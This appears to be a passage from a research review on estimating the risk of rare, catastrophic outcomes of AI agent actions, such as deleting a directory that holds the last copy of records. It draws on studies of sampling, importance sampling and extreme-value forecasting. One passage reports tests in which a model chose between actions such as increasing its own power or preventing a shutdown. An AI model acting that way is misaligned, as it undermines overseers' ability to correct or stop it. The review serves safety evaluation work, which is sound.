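No published study appears to have tested prompting a model to give the most dangerous diagnosis first. The closest is *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, which presented 24 urgent cases in the style of a patient, a general physician or a specialist. The model underestimated the urgency of ten cases in the patient style, six in the general physician style and three in the specialist style. The difference between the patient and specialist styles was barely statistically significant, and neither included a request for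 the worst case.

### Over-triage

Over-triage means sending patients for more urgent care than they need. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that a single catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. But false alarms can also harm patients. Over-triage crowds emergency departments, and *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* links crowding to worse outcomes.

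Like TRIDENT, a test that contains only emergencies cannot detect false alarms. In *IyàwóBench* (2026), which used cases from Nigerian primary care, six models scored 100% for safety because they kept none of the 100 emergency patients at the local clinic. The paper warns that the models may simply have been quick to refer people. A stricter score in *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) showed that one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had referred 77 of the 100 for care within a day instead of immediately, a delay that could kill someone with meningitis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recommended more urgent care than necessary.

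Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five older models with physicians and found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The problem often grew when the researchers rewrote the patient's message, for example in more emotional language. The comparison may favor the physicians, because the right answer was the majority vote of three of them, so at least two of the three were always counted as correct.

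### Cases the models may have seen

High recall may also reflect memorisation, because the STPA Handbook and the AI Incident Database are public and may have been in the models' training data. Removing company names from an incident does not rule this out, since the remaining details can still identify it.

Brodeur and colleagues used 143 published medical cases to check whether o1-preview did better on cases that could have been in its training data. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a drop of 20 points. Six cases that their owners had never released provide better evidence. The model's median score on them was 97%, but that score measured diagnostic reasoning in general, not the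 share of dangerous diagnoses it listed.

For deletions, a company could build a similar private test from its own records of lost and recovered files, including old directories that turned out to be junk.

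## Studies of many sampled forecasts from one model

Most hazard-list studies asked a model about each case only once. Asking again can reveal a disaster that the first answer missed, but only if the answers vary. The share of answers that include the disaster can measure its risk only if the model predicts it about as often as it would actually happen. Models trained to follow instructions often meet neither condition.

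### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In a test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o never produced an option with a 5% probability. To see whether a better prompt could fix the problem, they also tried ten prompts on five tasks, such as flipping a fair coin or choosing among five options with stated probabilities. For each prompt and task, they collected 200 draws and measured their distance from the target distribution, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

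Eight of the prompts asked for one outcome per call. One was a plain request, while others told the model how biased its earlier answers had been, showed it 20 example draws, or walked it through a sampling algorithm. All eight failed, with average distances from the target between 0.43 and 0.52. The two remaining prompts asked for the whole distribution in a single answer, either as a list of 20 outcomes or as probabilities that an ordinary program then sampled from. Both came within 0.03 of the target on average.

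The sampling algorithm failed partly because it needs a random number, which the model can't supply. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

Five other models showed the same pattern to different degrees. Plain sampling missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, while the list prompt came within 0.05 in all 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in every call, but GPT-5.4 returned 59 of the 100 numbers, with the most frequent one appearing in only 11% of calls.

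Separate lists put their outcomes in almost the same order, so the model was composing each list to have the right proportions rather than drawing 20 samples. A list of 20 also can't show an outcome rarer than 5% at its proper rate. Representing a 1-in-200 loss correctly requires a list of 200 or a request for probabilities. Even a distance of 0.03 is weak evidence about how well the lists represent rare outcomes, because leaving out a 0.5% outcome changes the distance by only 0.005.

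No published study seems to have checked whether disasters occur in long rollouts as often as the same model's own estimates imply. The closest evidence is from Jang and colleagues, who found that rewording an open-ended survey question between calls made the answers of four small models much more varied, while changing only the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Rewording the description of the server between rollouts is therefore an easy change worth trying.

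### Why training narrows the answers

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to give answers people prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the narrowing to raters' tendency to favour familiar text in the second step, which they call typicality bias. A forecast in which the disk space comes back and the job restarts is more familiar than one about a forgotten migration.

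A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Let $P_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before preference training, and suppose that raters add a bonus of $\alpha\log P_0(y)$ to its score. Preference training commonly maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from $P_0$. If all the answers are otherwise equally good, the result is

$$P(y)\propto P_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

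When $\alpha=\beta$, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If 0.5% of the original forecasts mentioned the lost records and the rest gave the same ordinary account, about one forecast in 40,000 would mention them after training.

Other kinds of training besides preference training also increase sampling error. Jang and colleagues measured this error at each stage of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. The error, measured as an average distance, was 0.24 after the model had learned to predict text, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. A version of another model, Qwen2.5, that had extra training on code but none on instructions sampled no worse than the original. Jang and colleagues point out that when training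 rewards one best answer, a model earns the most reward by repeating that answer.

Chat formatting can also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's restrict what the model writes. *PRISM* (2026) describes the result as repeated samples that follow the same paths, which makes rare outputs harder to find. Using a model that has not had instruction training would reduce the problem but not remove it, since all three such models that Jang and colleagues tested failed both five-option tasks.

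### What temperature can restore

Temperature is the usual setting for making a model's output more varied. At each step the model gives every possible next word a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A higher $T$ makes the probabilities more equal. A temperature of 2 would exactly undo the squaring in the example above if the forecast were one word long, but not in a long rollout, because temperature acts on each word separately rather than on the probability of the whole rollout.

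The narrowing can also be too strong for any usable temperature to undo. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the model's scores for the two options differed by 14.75. At a temperature of 1, the 30% option should appear about once in 2.5 million calls. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allowed, it should appear about once in 1,600. Making it appear 30% of the time would take a temperature of about 17.

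*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of stories written by GPT-OSS-120B with a score that roughly counts the distinct stories above a quality threshold. The score was 5.25 at a temperature of 1, 3.07 at 3 and 0.31 at 5, even though the model could choose only among its ten most likely words at the two higher settings. A rollout is also a story, so at high temperatures it would probably stop making sense before it reached a believable loss of records.

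### Training a model to sample what it states

The alternative is to change the probabilities themselves. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.5% and asked it to flip the coin once. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, perhaps because it favours the word "heads". GPT-4o chose heads in 85% of flips when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random one. Changing the temperature can't correct Qwen's error, because a higher temperature moves the probability of heads towards 50% and a lower one moves it towards 100%.

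Their training method draws 64 answers to the same prompt and gives each answer $x$ the reward

$$2\,\bigl(q(x)-f(x)\bigr),$$

where $q(x)$ is the target probability of that answer and $f(x)$ is its share of the other 63. If 43 of the other 63 flips are heads, another heads earns 2 × (0.005 − 0.683), or about −1.36, so the model learns to produce fewer. After training, the probability of heads was 4.1%.

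That is much better, but still eight times too high. If a simulator overstated the probability of a 1-in-200 loss by the same factor, the loss would have a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 100 rollouts, and anyone who estimated the risk by counting the rollouts that contained it would greatly overestimate it.

Arabi and colleagues also show why rare outcomes need special care in training. One simpler reward depends only on whether an answer is too common or too rare. By their calculation, it raises the probability of an outcome with a 0.1% target to about 1.1%. Another reward scores all 64 answers together by their distance from the target. They construct a case in which 64 rare outcomes share a total probability of 10%, and this reward favors a model that never produces any of them. A developer who compared simulators using small batches of rollouts could make the same mistake and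 choose one that produces no disasters.

On 100 distributions of kinds not seen in training, the method removed 36% of the error that exceeded what chance would produce. Choosing the best temperature for each distribution, using the right answer, removed 19%. A separate model, trained on urn draws and opinion surveys, also improved on prompts that left out the probabilities, where it had to infer them, for example from the balls in an urn. However, the method needs a finite set of possible answers and a known target for each, and nobody has such targets for the month after a deletion.

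### Asking for several outcomes with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, needs no training. It uses a model's ability to describe a distribution:

1. The user asks for several different outcomes in a single answer, each with a probability.
2. To look for rare outcomes, the user can ask only for those below a chosen probability. One Zhang and colleagues prompt requests five responses from "the tails of the distribution", each with a probability under 0.10.
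3. If the user needs only one outcome, an ordinary program draws it from the list using the stated probabilities.

For the directory, the prompt could be "List five things that could follow from this deletion, each with a probability below 1%." A limit of 10% would let the model fill the list with minor problems. Sampling from such a restricted list always produces an unlikely outcome, so how often a disaster comes up does not measure its risk.

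Zhang and colleagues reported that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, without making answers less accurate or less safe. Later comparisons were less favourable. With Arabi and colleagues' small model, most of the lists were unreadable or used invalid outcomes, and even the readable ones were far from the target. This may only mean that the method needs a larger model, since Zhang and colleagues reported that its benefits grow with model size.

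Geng and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so size does not explain their results. They found that asking for a list of varied responses, without probabilities, often produced more variety than verbalized sampling. Their own method, Gacha Decoding, did better still. The model first names the decisions that will shape its response. For the directory, these might be what the files were, who needs them and when that person notices. The model lists options for the first decision, a random number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision given that choice. Once an option has been picked for every decision, the model writes the response.

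On open-ended chat requests to Opus 4.8, verbalized sampling needed about 20 times as many responses as Gacha Decoding to produce the same variety. Gacha Decoding's variety fell by half when the model picked from its own lists instead of using an outside source of randomness.

Gacha Decoding gives every option on a list the same chance. If "the only copy of the customer records" is one of five options for what the directory held, a fifth of the rollouts will use that option, whether its real probability is one in 200 or one in a million.

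### More variety does not mean more real dangers

Most of these studies measured how much the responses differed rather than recall, and a varied set of responses can still have low recall. One new kind of response that Gacha Decoding found was a second-person horror story. Twenty rollouts of the deletion could differ in the engineer's name, the day of the week and the tone of the emails, yet all end with a restarted job and never mention the missing backup. Another set could end in a fire, a lawsuit and a sabotage plot, all unrelated to this directory, and also miss the backup.

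*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) comes closer to measuring recall because it uses questions with a known set of right answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request to list them all covered 92.8% of the set, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Most of the gap seems to come from where the instruction was placed, since a plain instruction in the system prompt (the text that sets up a chat before the user writes) covered 76.3%. Asking for probabilities therefore made little difference to how many right answers the model gave.

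The unlikely items on a list also change most from one request to the next. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 American airports. The most likely destinations settled after a few requests, while the unlikely ones kept changing. For a traveller leaving Atlanta, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave some probability to 15 airports in one answer and to 43 across 20 answers. For another departure city, a smaller Llama model reached 100 airports.

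Asking repeatedly for unlikely outcomes should therefore produce a longer list of dangers than asking once. But the smaller model's 100 airports are not evidence that it understood travel better, and without real travel data nobody can tell which additions were reasonable.

### Repeated reviews of code with a known flaw

Computer security offers a better test of recall, because reviewers can check whether a reported flaw exists. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing a flaw Heelan had already found by hand, and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no problem in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false reports, which brings the total to 102, possibly because some runs contained more than one report.

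A single review therefore had a recall of 8%. Of the 36 reports, 8 were real, a precision of 22%. With 8% recall, 36 runs would have a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once and would also produce about ten false reports. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code that included the same flaw, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Heelan put the ratio of real to false reports at about 1 to 50. Forecasts based on a description of the whole server might likewise mention the lost backup less often than forecasts that focus on the directory.

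In the larger test, the model also reported a real flaw that Heelan had not known about. Like the anaemia that the clinician missed, this flaw would count as a false alarm if the output were scored only against the known answer.

These rates measure how often the model found the flaw, not how likely the flaw was to exist. The flaw was always in the code, but 92 of the 100 reviews missed it. Similarly, the share of forecasts that mention losing the backup is not the probability that the backup will be lost.

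Later studies also found that a single review misses much of what repeated reviews catch. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of an image-processing library together reported four of five known flaws, but a typical scan reported only one. All ten scans agreed on most candidate problems, which hid how unreliable they were on the few that mattered.

Requiring several scans to agree would have removed most of these findings. The ten scans averaged about one flaw each, which gives about ten reports spread over four flaws. If a flaw had needed reports from five of the ten scans to count, probably no more than one of the four would have qualified.

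Agreement between runs worked much better in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran five Claude configurations five times each on small programs and compared the findings with those of a conventional scanning tool made by Snyk, their employer. Of the 158 findings that matched the tool's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all five runs would raise the share of matches from 50% to 86%.

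The two results probably differ because the models in Tal and colleagues' test were good at recognising familiar flaws in short programs, and found the same ones every time. A rare disaster is more like the flaws in the image library, which most scans missed. Requiring sampled forecasts to agree would remove forecasts of the disaster along with the false alarms.

Agreement among runs doesn't prove that a report is true, either. In one of Tal and colleagues' programs, all 25 model runs reported a database flaw in a function that only printed text. In another, all 25 reported a database flaw that the Snyk tool had missed, and this one was probably real. Someone would have to read the code to tell the two cases apart, because the number of reports was the same.

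Repeated sampling may never surface some flaws. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, had six models review four website plugins, each with a known flaw, using five prompts and three runs per prompt. The models found the flaws in 35% to 63% of attempts, but all 90 attempts on one plugin missed its flaw. That is compatible with a chance of detection anywhere from zero to about 3% per attempt. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same result across all three runs in 95% of cases, often by missing the flaw every time.

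Models generally found more of the known flaws when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for than when it was open-ended. Open-ended prompts often produced longer reports, including one from Claude with 48 findings. For the directory, this is a reason to work through a standard list of severe losses and ask about each one separately. But Neef and colleagues told the models the correct type of flaw. A user who doesn't know the danger would have to ask about every type and check the false alarms from each. Every plugin contained a flaw, so the study doesn't give a false-alarm rate for harmless code.

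## Estimating rare outcomes by importance sampling and extrapolation

Repeated sampling becomes impractical when an outcome appears in fewer than about one answer in 10,000. To estimate smaller probabilities, researchers have used importance sampling, methods that approach a rare output in stages, and extrapolation from less extreme cases.

These studies measure rare outputs of a language model, such as a harmful answer, not rare events in the world. If the model is a simulator, its outputs are rollouts, so the same methods could estimate how often the customer records are lost in a rollout. That estimate applies to a real server only if the simulator gives the loss roughly its real probability. Checking a model's probabilities against the real ones is hard even for ordinary text. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) points out that researchers do not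 have the true distribution of a language, so they struggle to judge a model's probabilities for rare sentences.

The judge's mistakes also have to be much rarer than the disaster, and the method has to work on long texts. An account of the month after a deletion could be thousands of words long, while several of these experiments used texts of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) or fewer.

### Harmful answers that appear after thousands of tries

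In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues asked five open models 313 harmful questions without trying to bypass the models' safety training. For each question, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 more in the ordinary way. Another model judged which answers were harmful. The table gives the share of questions that drew a harmful answer.

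| Model | Single answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 5 questions to about 232, or 74%. Some of that increase could come from the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of questions would have at least one false flag after 10,000 answers each. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests a lower error rate, because even if every flag for that model was false, the judge made only about one error per 50,000 answers. Unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers, its errors can't explain most of the 74%.

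The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per question the order reversed. Someone comparing two deletions with 20 rollouts each could likewise choose the more dangerous one.

### Sampling from a model altered to misbehave

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also moves the copy further from the original and makes the importance weights more uneven. Two adjustments limit this problem.

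Mixing averages the two models' probabilities for each next token. If the original model gets a share $\alpha$ of the average, the mixture can produce anything the original can, and no single token can have an importance weight above $1/\alpha$. This cap helps little in a long text because the token weights multiply. With equal shares, the cap is 2 for one token and about $10^{30}$ for 100 tokens.

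With switching, the altered copy writes only the opening and the original model writes the rest. Tokens from the original model have a weight of 1, so only the opening affects the answer's total weight. If the original model gives each token in the opening 1.1 times the probability that the altered copy gives it, the answer's weight is about 2.6 when the copy writes ten tokens and about 190 million when it writes 200. Switching probably suits harmful answers well, because the opening words often determine whether a model refuses. It would help less with a rollout in which the loss depends on something that happens three weeks later.

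To choose the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point, Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. They drew answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ under many random settings, then looked for the setting $\phi$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w(x_i)\,h(x_i)\,\log q_\phi(x_i).$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and $q_\phi(x_i)$ is the answer's probability under setting $\phi$. The weight $w(x_i)$ makes each kind of harmful answer count in proportion to how often the original model would write it. The formula therefore favours the setting most likely to reproduce the harmful answers found so far. If none of the trial copies writes about a forgotten migration, the formula does not favour settings that make such an answer more likely.

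With 1,000 samples per question, most estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling with 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested it on flattery and invented facts, using harmless but leading questions. The method was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

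These comparisons provide little evidence about even rarer answers. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which brute force found no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A question with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 would therefore enter the comparison only about 10% of the time, and brute force would then overstate its risk at least tenfold. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm or refute with 10,000 samples.

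### Small changes in wording

Estimates that take less compute made it possible to test how much a question's wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the questions 25 times each while keeping the meaning. This often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about one in eight million for the original wording to 28% for the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. The first figure is too small to check, but plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings took far fewer samples to produce a harmful answer.

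A precise estimate for one description of a server may therefore be inaccurate for another. Calling the directory "old exports" instead of "archived exports" could change the share of rollouts that end in a loss, even though the files are the same. This is another reason to reword the description between rollouts.

The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside users don't have for most of the strongest models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, and only on models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They describe, but did not test, an extension to conversations in which a second model plays the user. For a deletion, the rare event would usually be something that happens to the server or the company, so one would have to alter the model that simulates those events.

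### Extrapolating to the worst of many cases

If wording matters this much, the riskiest case may be one that nobody tested. A company whose agent will make 90,000 deletions has this problem if it can examine only 900. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the highest risk in a large set of queries from a much smaller sample.

Let $p$ be the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern called a Gumbel tail. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

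$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst query by the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 deletions has a simulated risk of 0.01%, and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of 0.1%. Then $-\log p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 deletions and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000.

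Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using two Claude models from 2024 and earlier versions of each without safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries based on samples of 900 were that close 86% of the time.

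The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a deployment look safer than it is. The baseline probably does worse because most of the scores it fits come from ordinary queries, which reveal little about the most dangerous ones.

The Gumbel method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, although 72% were off by less than one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A user who sees one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

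In a second test, which came closer to an agent choosing an action, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructions for different jobs, such as sales or medical assistant, and had it choose between two actions. One was a bad choice, such as increasing the model's power or preventing a shutdown. On average, the forecast for the highest probability of the bad choice was off by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most useful when none of the sampled instructions made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline.

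Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which the researchers could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. A simulator can describe the loss of the records in countless ways, so estimating each deletion's risk would require rollouts. With only 100 rollouts per deletion, the ten highest scores would mostly reflect luck. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that drew 100 or 500 answers to each query. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50%. They suggested using importance sampling to estimate each query's probability with less compute, and Angell and colleagues later developed this approach.

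The extrapolation also assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the sample. If the agent starts working for a department that keeps no backups, the line fitted to the earlier sample no longer applies.

### Searching prompts or extrapolating from activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with a different kind of extrapolation in a much simpler setting. They gave random prompts to tiny models of one to four layers, which chose the most likely next token, and estimated how often the models would choose a particular token. By running each model on more than four billion prompts, they had found that the target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

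Importance sampling worked best. It searched for prompts that made the target token more likely, then reweighted them. The main alternative split the model's internal activation for each prompt into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts, which turned 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones. This method beat plain sampling, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

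Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that estimate an outcome's probability without needing to find an example, because finding one can be much harder. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often found no prompt that triggered the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero. A user could easily mistake this zero for evidence of safety.

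Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on how much each kind of error costs. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1,$$

where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The recombination method tends to overestimate rare events, so it can do well on this score. When errors in both directions cost the same, a less biased method that Parulekar and Liu developed beat it on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. For a deletion that could destroy irreplaceable records, an overestimate is usually the cheaper mistake. That changes if every overestimate sends someone to search the backups for an hour.

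### Approaching a rare outcome in stages

Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If every case in $A_2$ is also in $A_1$, and so on, then

$$P(A_m)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_m\mid A_{m-1}).$$

Suppose 1 in 20 old directories holds customer records, somebody has removed the originals in 1 in 5 of those cases, and no other backup exists in half of the cases where the originals are gone. The chance of all three is 1 in 200, but each step is common enough to sample without difficulty.

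Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to models they can only query from outside. To study overlong replies, they start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 10% with the longest replies, which sets a length cutoff. They vary those prompts, accepting only variations whose replies are at least as long as the cutoff, then repeat with a higher cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply of 20,000 tokens or more was about 1 in 3,000, based on 3,700 queries. Plain sampling with the same number of queries would have produced about one such reply.

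Those prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, unlike ordinary requests. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Using a different model's vocabulary to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates that users would see.

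Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, keep the prompt fixed and vary the reply. They studied a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and asked how often it writes one that is very hard to read. Their method, Markov chain sampling, cuts a story at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If $s$ is the reading difficulty, it accepts the new version of a fixed-length story with probability

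$$\min\left(1,\;e^{b\,(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})}\right).$$

A larger $b$ pushes the stories more strongly towards difficult text. Dorman and colleagues ran the process with several values of $b$, then reweighted the results to recover the original model's probabilities. With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, this method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. The smallest estimates were still changing as the runs got longer, so only their order of magnitude is likely to be right.

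Many of the stories that scored as hardest to read were nonsense. One repeated "ru" dozens of times and scored as hard because the readability formula treats a long string of letters as a difficult word. Steering rollouts towards a high severity score could similarly produce text that scores as severe without describing a believable disaster.

Splitting and Markov chain sampling both need a score that rises gradually on the way to the rare event. Reply length and reading difficulty can rise this way, but "the records are lost" is either true or false. For the directory, the number of lost copies might work as a score, since a rollout could lose the three copies one at a time. This score would not help if a single command destroyed all of them at once.

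### Much rarer events

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of estimating the probability of rare events, such as an agent issuing a combination of commands that deletes important data. The ideal score for a partly written text is the probability that it will end in the event. Calculating that score for ten tokens from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could require summing over about $10^{47}$ possible texts. Before the first token, the ideal score is itself the probability that the user wants to estimate.

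Yang and colleagues instead train an altered copy of the model using a smooth stand-in for the event, and limit how far the copy moves from the original when the importance weights become too uneven. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this needs no examples of the event to start. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, with probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million in the easiest group to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training. In their comparison, Markov chain sampling found no examples of the events rarer than about one in 100,000.

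After training, estimates for GPT-2 from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs. An error that large can be acceptable. If the true risk of losing the records is 1 in 200, an estimate 16 times too low is 1 in 3,200, which is still above the 1-in-5,000 risk at which the deletion stops being worthwhile.

But Yang and colleagues used models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and chose events whose probabilities they could verify, such as the presence of particular tokens. A judge reading a month of simulated company emails would probably make mistakes far more often than once in a billion rollouts.

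### Applying the methods to simulated consequences

None of these studies applied its method to a model's description of an action's consequences. The table shows what each study varied, what access it needed and which outputs it measured.

| Study | What varied | Access needed | Outputs measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed question | Model internals | Harmful, flattering or invented answers |
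| Yang and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Model internals | Events with known probabilities |
| Dorman and colleagues | Continuations of a fixed opening | Sampled text | Hard-to-read or improbable stories |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Random prompts | Model internals | One chosen token |
| Eshra and colleagues | Random prompts | Replies | Overlong or repetitive replies |
| Jones and colleagues | Queries of a given kind | Token probabilities or many samples | Dangerous information, misaligned choices |

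The simulator need not be the same model as the agent, so a company could use an open model and have full access to the simulator's internals. However, an open model may know less than the strongest closed models about how companies keep backups.

Another option is to train a separate model to write the rare rollouts. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes samplers that steer partly written text towards a property that only the finished text can have. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) used a learned sampler to find low-reward outputs, then trained the original model to produce them less often. In a toy test with two-token outputs, this method kept reducing the probability of bad outputs after they became rare, while ordinary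 reinforcement learning made little further progress because it hardly ever sampled them.

For a simulator, only the sampler would be useful, because training the simulator to avoid the disasters the sampler finds would remove the outcomes the user wants to see. Zhao and colleagues used their sampler to find bad outputs but did not estimate how likely those outputs were.

If the user can name a possible cause of the disaster, a simpler approach works with any model. The user states the cause in the prompt, runs the rollouts, and multiplies the share that end in disaster by the real-world frequency of the cause. Suppose a company's records show that 1 in 200 old directories holds a last copy. If 90 of 100 rollouts that start from this fact end in permanent loss, this cause contributes a risk of 0.45%. Ahmed and Khalil did something similar when they drew workers' mistakes at their observed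 rates and simulated what followed. The approach replaces the simulator's estimate of how often the cause occurs with a measured frequency, but it leaves out every cause the user did not think to include.

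## Adversarial search for failures in simulated environments

Starting a simulation from a known cause of disaster works only if the user has thought of that cause. In adversarial search, the simulator looks for a cause instead. The user describes the server and the deletion, then adds an instruction such as "Fill in whatever this description leaves open so that the deletion does serious harm." The description leaves out what the files contain and whether anyone kept the originals. The simulator would probably fill those gaps with old logs and a working backup by default, but with the instruction it might write that an engineer removed the originals during a migration, which fits everything the agent has seen.

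Like a premortem prompt, this instruction can produce a disaster scenario even for a directory full of junk. The scenario is useful only if the added facts are plausible or someone can check them.

### Learning where failures are likely

Engineers used adversarial search on trained agents before anyone applied it to language models. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing, and counted hitting a wall or falling over as a catastrophic failure. A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts from random starting positions. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent made in its entire training.

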